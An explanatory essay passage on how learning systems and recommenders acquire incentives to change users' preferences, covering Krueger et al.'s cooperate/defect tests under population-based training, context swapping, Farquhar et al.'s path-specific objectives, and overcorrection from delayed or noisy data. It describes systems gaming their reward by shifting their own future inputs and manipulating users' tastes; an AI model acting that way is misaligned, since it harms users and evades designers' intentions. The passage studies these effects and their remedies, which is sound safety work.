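Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, try to remove a system's incentive to change people. They prefer this to giving the system an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments. They designed very simple tests of whether a learning program improves its results by changing its own future inputs.

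In one test, the program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting increases the current reward by 0.5 but reduces the next one by 1. Always defecting gives a reward of −0.5 each time, and always cooperating gives 0. The researchers trained the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. If it learns to cooperate, the training is using the program's influence on its own future situation.

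Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Many failed after the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but a copy that usually cooperated was often in a position to earn a higher reward when the copies were compared. Selection therefore favoured cooperation, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons.

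An A/B test could lead a company to choose a recommender that changes its users' tastes, even if the recommender wasn't trained to do so. Suppose two models each learn only to predict the next click. One gets clicks on 50% of its recommendations throughout the test. The other starts at 48%, but makes its users' tastes easier to satisfy and reaches 55% after a month. A company that chooses the model with the higher final rate will choose the second.

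Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the copies through separate environments so that if one copy cooperates, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation almost to its normal level in most versions of the tests, though with ten copies and very frequent selection it sometimes stayed as high as 20%.

Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where users became more interested in topics they saw articles about and more loyal to a service that suited them. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away some kinds of user faster, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think it is unsuitable when groups of users grow apart, because a model adapted to one group then has to serve another with different tastes.

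### Giving no credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward calculation to remove a system's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence could easily do harm, as with someone's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part.

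Suppose a recommender can show a woman an angry video or a news summary. If it shows the video, she will watch for 5 minutes today, and because the video makes her more interested in others like it, she will watch for 12 minutes tomorrow. If it shows the summary, she will watch it for 6 minutes today and other videos for 8 minutes tomorrow. A recommender with the ordinary objective of maximizing total watch time would show the angry video, since that yields 17 minutes rather than 14.

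Under the path-specific objective, the system calculates tomorrow's viewing as if her interests had developed as they would under a default action, which here is showing the summary. The angry video is now credited with 5 + 8 = 13 minutes, so the system chooses the summary.

But if she would watch the angry video for 7 minutes today, it scores 7 + 8 = 15 and wins. The video still changes her interests just as much, although the system gets no credit for the change. Removing an incentive therefore doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful, and that proving this is an unsolved problem. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that maximised immediate engagement had no incentive to plan changes in its users' preferences, but it still shifted them.

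The objective is also difficult to calculate. To measure tomorrow's 8 minutes directly, researchers would have to show the woman the angry video while preventing it from changing her interests. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these effects more than one step ahead, so developers have to rely on a causal model of the user. If the model underestimates how much the video changes her interests, the system is still partly rewarded for changing them.

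### Correcting influence too late

Even a good measure of influence can lead to bad corrections if it arrives late. Suppose topic A's click rate has been stable at 0.70 and a company wants to bring it back to 0.50. As before, users move a fifth of the way towards the feed's content each week, with no organic change. Each week, the company sets topic A's share of the feed to 0.50 minus twice the excess, which is the latest measured click rate minus 0.50. A measured rate of 0.70 leads to a share of 0.10. The table also shows a gentler rule, which subtracts half the excess.

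| Week | Strong correction, current data | Strong correction, data four weeks old | Gentle correction, data four weeks old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With old data, the strong correction continues after the problem has gone, pushes users too far the other way, and then overcorrects again. Giving everyone a balanced feed would have brought the rate to 0.57 by week 5 without swings. The gentle rule works well here, but it would respond more slowly to a sudden harmful change. A company also has to know roughly how fast its users change to choose how strong the correction should be.

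Sampling noise makes it harder to tell when a correction is needed. If a company asks 400 people in each of two groups a yes-or-no question, and about half say yes, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1 point, the company would need about 39,000 people in each group. If it reacts to every difference in the smaller survey, it will mostly be correcting chance fluctuations, but waiting for more data delays the correction.

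A company may replace a system before it finishes measuring that system's effects. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, while most of the learned changes in LinkedIn's test of ads had not levelled off after three months. A developer that updated every five hours would release more than 400 versions while waiting three months for a result.

A company that compares each version only with the one before can also miss influence that builds up over frequent updates. Suppose it allows a shift of up to 0.05 per update, and twelve monthly updates each move users by 0.02 in the same direction. Every update passes, but after a year the total shift is 0.24. The company could detect this by keeping a randomly chosen group on the original version all year, though that group would miss a year of improvements.
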